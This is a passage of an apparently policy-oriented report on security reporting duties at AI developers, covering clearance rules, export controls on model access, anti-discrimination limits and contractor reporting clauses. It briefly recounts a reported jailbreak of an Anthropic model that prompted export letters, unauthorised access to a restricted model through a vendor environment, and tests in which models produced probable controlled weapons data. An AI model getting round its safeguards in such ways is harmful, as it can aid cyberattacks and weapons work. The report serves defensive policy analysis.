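| Unusual gain of $10,000 or more; garnishment of wages | No | Yes |
| Direct involvement in foreign business; foreign bank account; foreign property | No | Yes |
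| Voting in a foreign election; adopting a child who is not a US citizen | No | Yes |
| Marriage; a live-in partner; a foreign roommate for more than 30 days | No | Yes |

A "No" means only that SEAD 3 does not list the item at that level. Agencies can add their own requirements, and another item may cover the same facts. An engineer with a Secret clearance doesn't have to report a marriage as such, but if she marries a foreign citizen she has to report the relationship.

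### Travel

Clearance holders must submit an itinerary and get approval before an unofficial trip abroad. DCSA treats a trip as official only if it directly supports a US government contract, so a cleared engineer who flies to her employer's London office to work on a consumer product is on unofficial travel.

Approval under DCSA's guidance is mostly procedural. The employee submits the itinerary. The company enters it in the government's system and sends the employee a link to official travel-safety advice. If the destination country appears in the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, the company also arranges a briefing. Under SEAD 3, an agency can still refuse a trip it considers an unacceptable risk.

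A traveller who departs from the approved itinerary or takes an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico has five business days after returning to report it. In an emergency, she should tell the company before she leaves and file the full report within five business days of her return. Travel to Puerto Rico, Guam and other US territories does not count as foreign travel. Contractors had until 24 August 2022 to start reporting travel, a later deadline than for the other items, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*.

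### Foreign friends and colleagues

A continuing relationship with a foreign national is reportable if it involves affection, personal obligation or intimate contact. It makes no difference whether the two people meet in person or only online. SEAD 3 also covers any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information, which could take in a great many conversations. DCSA narrows this to cases that meet all three of these conditions:

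1. The clearance holder knows the person's name and nationality.
2. The clearance holder has shared personal information that the public could not reasonably be expected to find and that they would not willingly make public.
3. The contact is recurring, or the clearance holder expects it to recur.

After the first report, an update is due only when the nature of the contact changes significantly.

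SEAD 3 defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or US national. The term therefore includes permanent residents such as Abdulrahman Alfozan, unlike "foreign person" in export law. A cleared engineer would have had to report a close friendship with him, but not simply working with him. DCSA does not require reports of contact that is solely part of official duties, and cleared staff at multinational companies need to report continuing associations there only if they involve closer bonds. But colleagues can become close friends, so a cleared engineer at a lab with many foreign staff may have to consider several times a year whether a relationship must be reported.

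### Approaches and media contacts

Clearance holders must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, a term that includes terrorist groups. They must also report attempts to get classified or legally protected information out of them through questioning, blackmail, coercion or enticement.

Section 117.8 is wider in one respect, because it requires the company to report efforts by anyone, of any nationality, to elicit information from a cleared employee. The company must also report any contact that suggests a foreign intelligence service may be targeting the employee. The wording does not require the information to be classified, so if the parent in OpenAI's playground scenario questioned a cleared engineer, a federal rule might apply as well as company policy.

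Clearance holders must report a conversation with a journalist who seeks classified or legally protected information, even if they reveal nothing. SEAD 3's definition of the media includes a person who mainly publishes information online, such as a newsletter writer. DCSA's letter seems to add a second condition, that an inquiry has found mishandling or an unauthorised disclosure. The letter does not override the regulation, which requires compliance with SEAD 3, so it is safer to report the contact either way. A journalist's question about an unreleased commercial product is not on the federal list, though company policy may cover it.

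### Money and property

People with Top Secret clearance must report a sudden gain of $10,000 or more if it is unusual. SEAD 3 lists inheritances and winnings as examples but not employee shares, which can bring an AI engineer far more than $10,000 in one sale. Engineers who expect a large payment should ask in advance whether they must report it.

Foreign property includes a timeshare that gives a right to use a home. Diversified funds don't count unless they hold only foreign property. At every clearance level, DCSA's guidance also covers cryptocurrency backed by a foreign state and wallets hosted by a foreign exchange, if the owner knows about the foreign link.

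### Reporting other cleared people

SEAD 3 makes peer reporting a duty. A clearance holder must report another clearance holder for any of the following:

- unwillingness to follow rules or cooperate with security requirements;
- unexplained wealth or excessive debt;
- alcohol abuse;
- illegal drug use or other drug activity;
- apparent mental health problems, where there is reason to believe they may affect the person's ability to protect information;
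- criminal conduct;
- misuse of government property or information systems;
- anything else that raises doubts about whether the person should keep their clearance.

Some of these are hard for coworkers to judge. A colleague's new car could suggest unexplained wealth, or the colleague may have bought it with money from a share sale. The last item is so open-ended that a cautious person may not know what they can safely ignore.

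The duty to report on others covers only people who are also subject to SEAD 3. If a cleared engineer sees an uncleared colleague copying model weights, this item doesn't require her to report it, though her employment contract may. If she thinks the colleague is spying, the company has its own duty, described below.

### From the employee to the government

A cleared employee at a contractor reports to the facility security officer. DCSA requires each company to have a written procedure for receiving these reports, including reports about colleagues. The officer enters the report in the Defense Information System for Security, the Defense Department's personnel security database. DCSA treats a marriage or a foreign friendship as a routine report, and an arrest or a foreign bank account as an incident. If a foreign intelligence service may be involved, the officer should also contact the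 company's DCSA counterintelligence agent.

The company must promptly send the nearest FBI field office a written report of actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations, with a copy to DCSA. The rule also covers offices and teams that do no classified work.

The facility security officer works for the company but must pass reportable matters to the government, so an employee who mentions a serious debt to the officer should expect the officer to report it. Telling the officer about an outside role may not satisfy the company's conflict-of-interest policy, so the employee may have to tell the ethics team as well.

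Section 117.8 gives some protection to people who are the subject of a report and to those who make one. The company must not report rumour or innuendo. If a source was expressly promised confidentiality, the government can withhold the source's identity from the subject of the report. The regulation cites *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 appeals court decision, for the principle that a company may not be liable for defamation for making a report that the rule requires. That passage does not mention the colleague who first raised the concern.

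### How the government weighs a report

Officials called adjudicators decide whether a reported matter affects the person's clearance. They apply SEAD 4, a set of 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, finances, alcohol and criminal conduct. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints them in full. Adjudicators must consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, why it happened and whether someone could use it to pressure them. They resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

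When new information emerges about a current clearance holder, SEAD 4 tells adjudicators to consider whether the person reported it voluntarily, answered questions truthfully and sought help where appropriate. Adjudicators may not draw a negative conclusion solely because someone has had mental health counselling.

Guideline B covers foreign influence. A foreign contact is a concern if it divides the person's allegiance or exposes them to manipulation or pressure. Adjudicators consider the country involved, including whether it is known to target US citizens for sensitive information. The guideline lists six circumstances that can reduce the concern:

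- Given the relationship, the country and the foreign person's job, the clearance holder is unlikely to have to choose between that person and the United States.
- The clearance holder's loyalty to the foreign side is minimal, or their ties to the United States are deep and long-standing.
- The contact is casual and infrequent.
- The contact is on US government business, or the agency has approved it.
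- The clearance holder promptly reported contacts, requests or threats as the agency required.
- A foreign financial interest is too small or routine to serve as leverage.

The guideline lists failure to report a foreign association as a possible ground for refusing a clearance. Prompt reporting is on the list above and can help a person's case, so the effect of a foreign friendship can depend on whether the person reported it themselves.

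Someone who reports honestly can still be denied a clearance. In one Defense Department case, administrative judge Coacher (2022) denied a clearance because the applicant had not overcome concerns about foreign influence. The decision came more than 19 months after the department set out its reasons. Adjudicators have options short of refusal, such as issuing a warning or recommending approval with conditions that manage the risk.

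### What silence can cost

A person who fails to report can lose their clearance, and may also lose their job if it requires one. Section 117.8 also requires the company to have a graduated scale of discipline for security violations and to track those violations, so that it can spot patterns of carelessness or a potential insider threat. The company must still report adverse information about a cleared employee even if the employee resigns.

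These penalties are administrative. Lying on the government's vetting questionnaire is riskier, because a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. SEAD 4 also treats intentional falsification as a significant concern in itself, so lying about a harmless friendship can hurt a person's case for a clearance more than disclosing it would.

### An engineer with a job offer from abroad

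Suppose an engineer with a Top Secret clearance adapts AI models for an intelligence agency. A close friend from graduate school has returned to his own country and manages research at an AI company that that country's government partly owns. In March 2026 he offers her a job there.

SEAD 3 has no item for job offers, so she might wrongly conclude that she has nothing to report. But she should already have reported the friendship, and the offer changes it significantly enough to require an update. An appendix to SEAD 3 lists the details that a report on a foreign national must contain:

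| Required detail | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Name | The friend's full name |
| Citizenship | His home country, and any other citizenship she knows of |
| Occupation | Research manager at the company, which the state partly owns |
| Nature of the relationship | Personal since 2017; also business since March 2026, when he offered her the job |
| Duration and frequency of contact | Nine years; weekly messages and about one visit a year |
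| Current status | Continuing; she has not accepted the offer or taken any money |

The offer does not by itself make her friend a suspected intelligence contact. But if he also asks which models the agency uses, and she knows the answer is classified, she must report attempted elicitation as well. That report must include the date, the people involved, how he contacted her, his electronic address, what he wanted to know and the current status of the matter.

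If she flies out for an interview, she must submit her itinerary in advance, including the planned meeting with a foreign company. If she agrees to advise the company, she must report the role as direct involvement in foreign business, ideally before she starts. With a Secret clearance, she would not have to report the advisory role under that item, but she would still have to report the friendship, the question and the trip.

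An adjudicator would probably worry about the state's stake in the company and the friend's question. Her prompt reporting of both and her long-standing ties to the United States count in her favour. If she declines the job and stops discussing work with him, she has a reasonable case for keeping her clearance. The case is much weaker if she takes a paid role, and weaker still if DCSA learns of the offer from someone else.

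### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The version of section 117.8 in force in July 2026 still requires contractors and their cleared employees to follow SEAD 3, but the vetting process has changed. In April 2026, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations, the repeat background checks on cleared contractor staff. The government now relies on continuous vetting, which includes automated record checks, and on a new questionnaire from each cleared employee, at every clearance level, five years after their last one.

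An engineer who never reported a flat abroad will have to answer a new set of questions, and a false answer would be worse than failing to report the flat in the first place.

Federal agencies are also moving to a stricter deadline. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) requires people who work for or on behalf of the government to update certain questionnaire answers within three business days of a change. Which answers they must update depends on how risky the post is. The list for low-risk posts includes arrests and new citizenships but not foreign friends. Agencies can set additional requirements, so a cleared engineer should ask which deadlines apply to her.

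In 2025, the government updated the form companies complete on foreign ownership, control or influence. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on industrial security, an industry representative complained that one question about agreements with foreign persons was too broad. The committee's policy working group planned to review the whole industrial security programme, with recommendations due within about four months.

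### Government help with vetting AI staff

AI companies may get government help with vetting personnel under NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum. It directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" vetting help, shared threat intelligence and joint security tests. Companies can decline, and law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* also describes the effort as voluntary.

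The short vetting provision does not specify whether agencies would check names against government records, train company investigators or do something else. It gives uncleared staff no new duty to report and does not turn a company's background check into a security clearance.

The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026, but it is unclear whether any help with vetting resulted. The memorandum does not require agencies to announce the partnerships, so one could exist without the public or most of a company's staff knowing.

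### The British duty

Britain calls its monitoring of cleared people "aftercare". People with Security Check or Developed Vetting clearance, the levels that give access to more sensitive material, must report significant changes in their circumstances, such as a marriage, a new live-in partner, serious money trouble or a criminal charge. Developed Vetting, the higher of the two, also involves regular security appraisals. The main difference from the American system is that SEAD 3 lists specific events, sometimes with a threshold such as $10,000 or 30 days, while British practice starts from a change in the person's life. A researcher who moves from a cleared post in London to one in San Francisco therefore cannot assume that the same events are reportable.

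### Should labs adopt these rules for uncleared staff?

The best argument for applying similar rules to AI developer staff is that the harm a person can do depends on what they can access, whether or not the government has classified it. For government work, SEAD 4 already treats the risk from someone in a sensitive position as equivalent to the risk from someone with classified access. A researcher who can copy the weights of a leading model might do comparable damage.

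SEAD 3 is also clearer than many company policies. Terms such as "continuing association" and "unusual infusion of assets of $10,000 or greater" give employees a better idea of what to disclose than "conflict of interest" does. The clearance system also gives people a reason to report early, because doing so counts in their favour.

The clearance system takes a lot of work to run. According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, the Defense Department and industry recognised early on that individual travel reports would be a challenge for more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities. In September 2026 an industry representative told NISPPAC that unresolved continuous vetting alerts had stopped some staff from moving to new positions, according to Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security handled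 more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and rated 92% of them low-risk. Those alerts are not self-reports, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many harmless entries a lab would have to read.

The list would also work badly at a company with many foreign employees. A cleared US citizen may have two or three foreign friends to report. A researcher who grew up in India or France would have to report most of her family and perhaps half her friends. Her employer would learn mainly where she comes from, which it already knows, and reporting would burden her much more than her American colleagues. A list of every employee's foreign relatives, debts and medical treatment would also be valuable to the intelligence services the lab is trying to keep out.

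A lab can't easily copy the procedure that comes with the list, either. Clearance holders accept intrusive questions in return for access to government secrets. Trained adjudicators judge their answers against published guidelines, with some opportunity for review. A private employer may have only a small security team and no appeal process. If it resolved every doubt in favour of security, as SEAD 4 requires, people could lose their jobs over harmless friendships.

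These objections apply less to attempts to elicit information, suspected intelligence contacts, and paid or unpaid work for a foreign government. All three bear directly on theft, and an employee gives up little privacy by reporting one that turns out to be harmless. A lab therefore has good reason to require anyone with sensitive access to report them. The case is much weaker for marriages, roommates, ordinary debts, medical treatment and routine holidays. No published figures cited here show that reporting such matters has prevented thefts at AI companies, and requiring these reports would burden staff for an uncertain gain in security.

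## Nationality, export controls and access to models

For most jobs at an AI developer, the employer has no reason to ask which passport someone holds. It has to check that every new hire may work in the United States, and its interest normally ends there. Export-control law is the main exception. Because of it, an employer needs to know a worker's immigration status, and sometimes their nationality, in four situations:

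- The job gives access to technology or source code that the government controls.
- The job involves testing whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, and the answers may themselves be controlled.
- The employer is sponsoring a visa. On petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, and a few others, it must certify whether it needs an export licence to let the worker reach its technology.
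- The government has ordered the company to keep a particular model from foreign persons, as it did in June 2026.

### The deemed-export rule

US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. An engineer can release technology by explaining it in a meeting or letting a colleague read it on a screen. If the developer's London office releases the controlled technology to an Indian engineer there, that is a deemed re-export to India. British and EU export controls generally apply when technology leaves the territory, and they have no equivalent general rule for sharing it with foreign colleagues in the same office.

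Two sets of American regulations matter here, and they treat nationality differently.

| | Export Administration Regulations (EAR) | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) |
| Subject | Mainly civilian items that also have military uses | Defence articles |
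| Controlled information | "Technology" | "Technical data" |
| Country that counts | The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence | Every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residence |

If an engineer on a work visa was born an Iranian citizen and later became Canadian, showing controlled technology to her is an export to Canada under the EAR and may need no licence. Under the ITAR, it is also an export to Iran.

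It is less clear which parts of an AI system these rules cover. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates a model's weights, the content it produces, and any use of the running model. The rules fit weights best, because whoever receives the weights has the technology itself. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. The Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule, and a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the entry, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI capability, points out that dropping the 2025 rule left the underlying export-control powers intact. BIS could still use those powers to control weights in another way.

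### How a test can produce controlled information

The legal definitions of technology and technical data depend on the information's content, not on whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, worked with an expert who had done export classification work for DDTC and asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of defence article. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as ITAR technical data, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The testers asked straightforward questions without trying to get around safeguards. They didn't build anything to check that the answers were correct, or measure how often such answers appear, so the result shows only that models can produce them.

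Inside a developer the risk is greater, because internal models may be more capable than public ones and have fewer guardrails. Suppose a foreign national tests an unreleased model to see whether it can help design a missile guidance system. The company may have made an unlicensed export if all of these are true:

1. The answer contains information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.
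2. The information does not qualify as already public. A model that repeats a textbook usually causes no problem, but one that combines scattered facts into a new design may.
3. The tester is a foreign person.
4. The regulations require a licence for that information and her country, and no exception applies.

Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company can be liable even if nobody intended the result. The same reasoning applies to some hacking tests, because the EAR also control certain tools for attacking computer systems. A tester can't know before asking a question whether the answer will be controlled, and an expert can take hours to work that out afterwards. Neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when the article appeared.

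### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before it exported or transferred either of its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

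This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. He did not explain the specific threat.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), an Amazon researcher had found one in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic, however, said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend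 access* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

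Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which would include permanent residents. Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which excludes them under the EAR. An employee with a green card could therefore have lost access under Anthropic's description even though the regulatory term does not cover them.

Anthropic staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026) reported that the letter did not release Fable 5. So for four more days, the exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff covered Mythos 5, which had stronger hacking abilities, but not Fable 5.

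On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on releases of future models and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that similar restrictions could recur, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

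The legality of the first letter is doubtful. Law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, described treating a model or remote access to one as an export as novel. BIS had concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Someone who can only use a model seems closer to a person running a program than to one reading its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the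 government's powers.

BIS (2026) describes the November rule as a measure on remote access to advanced chips and servers, aimed at data centres in third countries. Developers therefore still have no general rule on when foreign staff need a licence to use a model, and a single letter can quickly change whether they need one.

### What a technology control plan does

Companies in defence, aerospace and semiconductors have managed deemed exports for decades with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI developer would take roughly the following steps.

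1. Classify the technology. Export staff compare source code, hardware designs and planned tests with the control lists. They also record any order about a named model. Most of what a developer does will need no licence for most people.
2. Identify who can reach it. The list has to include administrators and contractors as well as the project team. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to businesses, warns that people can also reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated system that sends it requests.
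3. Collect status. The export team asks everyone in the affected roles whether they are a foreign person, and asks for countries only from those who are.
4. Screen. It checks names against the government's lists of restricted people and organisations. For more sensitive roles, it also looks at the person's foreign ties.
5. Seek a licence or wall off the work. Each deemed-export application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for the risk of diversion. While they decide, the employee must stay away from the controlled work.
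6. Log access. Other industries record who opened which file. A model can generate controlled information on request, so a developer needs to record the prompts and the answers. The logs may then contain controlled information too, and the plan has to cover anyone who can read them.

Consider four people who join a team that tests an unreleased model for help with weapons design. The plan would treat them like this:

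| Tester | Foreign person? | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | No export licence; the same security checks as everyone in the role |
| Indian citizen with a green card | No | The same as the US citizen |
| German citizen on a work visa | Yes | Check whether an EAR exception applies; seek a licence for anything it doesn't cover, including ITAR data |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Yes | Seek an EAR licence where one is needed; stay out of tests likely to produce ITAR data |

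The last row is strict because the State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. The EAR have exceptions for nationals of some partner countries but no comparable one for China. Just Security suggests keeping an employee who is a Chinese national out of tests designed to elicit weapons information, while letting her keep access to models for other work.

### Substantive contacts under ITAR section 126.18

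Under section 126.18 of the ITAR, a person's access to defence technology can depend on their foreign ties as well as their citizenship. The State Department wrote the section mainly for foreign companies that receive American defence technology and employ people of several nationalities. A company may share the technology with some of these employees if the host government has cleared them, or if the company has screened them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries such as China.

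Substantive contacts include regular travel to such a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Under the section, nationality alone does not bar someone from access, but an employee with substantive contacts is presumed to pose a risk of diversion. A French engineer who draws a salary from a Chinese institute would raise more concern than a colleague who was born in China, left as a child and has no ties there.

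An American developer can borrow this test for its own screening, but section 126.18 does not exempt it from needing a licence to release technical data to foreign staff in the United States. The test considers contact with "nationals" of a restricted country, which could include phone calls to a grandmother, so a careless reviewer could still judge people by nationality.

Just Security proposes that developers scale screening to access. Most foreign staff would need only the status question and the check against government lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests would have their substantive contacts reviewed. The few who could copy raw weights or disable safeguards would face vetting closer to that for a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks. Some of this is hard for a private company. California's background-check law,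 which a later section covers, restricts reports from outside investigators, and the government help mentioned in the June 2026 presidential memorandum is optional and undefined.

### Asking about status without discriminating

A company that asks about nationality and then limits access to comply with export controls can easily break discrimination law. The two most important federal statutes are section 1324b of title 8 and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Section 1324b bars employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents. Title VII bars employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin in hiring, pay, promotion and assignments. It also protects people on temporary visas.

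The EAR limit the conflict between export law and section 1324b by defining a foreign person partly by reference to that statute. A company can therefore release technology without a deemed-export licence to the people whom section 1324b protects from citizenship discrimination. An employer that advertises a job for "US citizens only, because of export controls" excludes permanent residents and refugees whom the export rules treat the same as citizens. Section 1324b allows an employer to require citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, as for some classified work, but the EAR and ITAR do not require it for ordinary employment.

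In an April 2023 fact sheet, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division advises employers subject to export controls to keep the export assessment separate from the check on permission to work, which they record on Form I-9.

The department published the fact sheet alongside a settlement with General Motors. It had concluded that the company combined the two checks and required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. Neither check required the passport, because General Motors needed no export licence to employ a permanent resident and new hires may choose which acceptable documents to show for Form I-9. The company agreed to pay a civil penalty of $365,000, separate the two checks and train its staff.

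A developer can avoid that mistake by asking everyone entering an affected role the same question: "Are you a US citizen or national, a lawful permanent resident, a refugee or an asylee? Answer yes or no; you don't need to say which." Only people who answer no need further export questions, and they can then list the countries that count under the EAR and ITAR. "Where are you from?" is a bad substitute because people may answer with their birthplace or ancestry, and many US citizens were born abroad.

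It is safest to ask after the company has made an offer and before it grants access. The job advertisement can warn that the role involves export-controlled information and may depend on a licence. If the people choosing between candidates don't know anyone's status, a rejected applicant will find it harder to argue that status affected the decision. For the same reason, the export team should collect the answers on its own form, store them apart from the I-9 records and tell the hiring manager only what access the person may have.

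Questions about substantive contacts need the same care. A developer that asks every tester of unreleased models about paid work for foreign governments is screening by role. If it asks only testers with Chinese surnames, it risks a Title VII claim, even if it has good security reasons.

Hiring is difficult when the best candidate for a testing job is a Chinese citizen on a work visa and the export licence could take months. Section 1324b's ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't protect him, but Title VII forbids the employer to reject him for his national origin. A documented licence requirement for that job is a much better defence than a manager's feeling that Chinese applicants are too much trouble.

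### The dispute over foreign staff

Some people want much stricter limits. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that weak federal oversight of AI companies is a national security threat, according to Mint. She argued that a spy can gain valuable information without stealing a whole model, such as what a company is working on and who its partners are. The Information reported that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees at US labs from the most advanced models before the industry objected, according to Just Security.

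A broad bar has the advantage of simplicity. A company wouldn't have to predict which of a model's answers are controlled or judge which friendships are suspicious. The bar would also cover an employee whom a foreign state recruits years after the company screened her.

The argument against shutting out people from abroad is that American AI depends heavily on them. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo, a think tank's research programme, which found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of the China-educated researchers, 72% worked at US institutions. China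 recruits actively and is the main alternative for people the United States shuts out.

These figures don't show how many employees a bar would affect. They cover researchers across the field, and AI companies do not publish equivalent figures for their staff. "Foreign-born" also includes naturalised citizens, and "foreign-educated" includes Americans who studied abroad, neither of whom are foreign persons. The closest company figure is Newsweek's count of 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Because that count covers the whole period, it may include people who have since left or become permanent residents. It also leaves out people on other visas.

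*Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share-sale filing that immigration limits could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled staff. The filing also lists "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" as a possibility, but doesn't claim that any have happened. This is weak evidence of how much harm a nationality bar would do, because companies have a commercial interest in hiring from the widest possible pool and a prospectus lists risks without measuring them.

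Because Abdulrahman Alfozan is a permanent resident, a ban based on export law would not have applied in the OpenAI recording case, which supporters of tighter scrutiny cite. A ban on all foreign nationals would have covered him, but it would also exclude many permanent residents whom section 1324b protects, and it would probably need new legislation or a specific government order to be lawful. Neither ban would apply to a US citizen who sells secrets.

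The case for restricting foreign staff is strongest when a test is likely to produce export-controlled information, because a company that ignores the licence requirement would be breaking the law. The case is much weaker for ordinary use of a model. Reviewing the contacts and conduct of everyone with sensitive access would give the employer more relevant information than nationality does, and would cover the citizens and permanent residents whom export screening leaves out.

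## What contractors, outside testers and leavers must declare

Many people with sensitive access to a model aren't employed by its developer. They may label data for a vendor, test models for a security firm or come through a staffing agency, and most have never signed the developer's code of conduct. The developer can impose duties on them only through a chain of contracts.

### How a duty passes down the chain

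A contract normally binds only the parties who sign it. If a developer's contract requires a vendor to report security incidents, that duty doesn't extend to the vendor's subcontractors or staff. The usual solution is a flow-down clause, which requires each company to include the same duty in its contracts with its own subcontractors and workers.

Other fields already rely on such clauses. Under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, a company that processes personal data for a customer must pass the same duties to any subcontractor and tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. US Defense Department contracts require contractors to report cyber incidents that affect certain defence information within 72 hours of discovering them, and to include the clause in relevant subcontracts. Neither rule is aimed at commercial model weights, so a developer must write its own clause for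 them.

Notice periods add up when a report passes from one company to the next. If a subcontractor has 72 hours to tell the vendor about an incident, and the vendor has another 24 hours to tell the developer, both can meet their deadlines and the developer may still wait four days to hear that someone copied a restricted model. The developer would hear sooner if the subcontractor told both companies at the same time.

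The clause must also state when the duty to report begins. A worker who sees an unfamiliar login can rarely confirm a breach, so a duty that begins with a "confirmed incident" may never begin for her. A duty that begins with reasonable suspicion produces more false alarms but leaves the investigation to people with the logs. The worker also has to know what is normal. The Frontier Model Forum recommends clearly scoped acceptable-use policies for any third party that handles model assets for testing. A tester can use such a policy to work out what she may do and therefore what she should report.

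### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a staffing agency employs a contractor and places her with a vendor that rates a developer's chatbots. The agency's handbook requires her to take concerns to her account manager. When her login opens a model she has never heard of, she reports it to him. He doesn't know why this matters, and he would rather not tell an important client that something went wrong. Her confidentiality agreement forbids her to contact the client herself, so the developer never finds out.

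The developer can prevent this by putting the name and address of its own security contact in her joining papers, with written permission to use it without asking the agency. A shared mailbox that several people monitor is safer than one named person, who may change jobs. The agency still handles pay and discipline, but it should not be able to punish her for using the contact. The developer can require this in its contract with the agency. This matters because the whistleblower protections in SB 53 cover certain employees (a later section explains where this leaves contractors).

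In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. Anthropic has confirmed only part of this account. One member of the group worked for a company contracted by Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly guessed where the model was, partly from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Its members had not used the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

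Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* attributes the detail about the contractor to a person Bloomberg interviewed, so the evidence for the contractor's role is mainly that person's account. The reports cited here do not give the outcome of the investigation.

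If the account is right, a duty to report access that should have been closed would have applied to the contractor from the first day. Someone enjoying the access is unlikely to report it, but colleagues at the vendor might. The Mercor detail also suggests that incident clauses should cover more than weights and passwords. A list of a developer's naming habits could help an outsider find a hidden model, but a vendor that loses one may think the loss trivial.

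David Lindner, a security chief at another company, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. A developer that approves 40 companies won't know who can open the model unless it requires each company to keep a list of people with access and report changes to it.

### Access as a thing to declare

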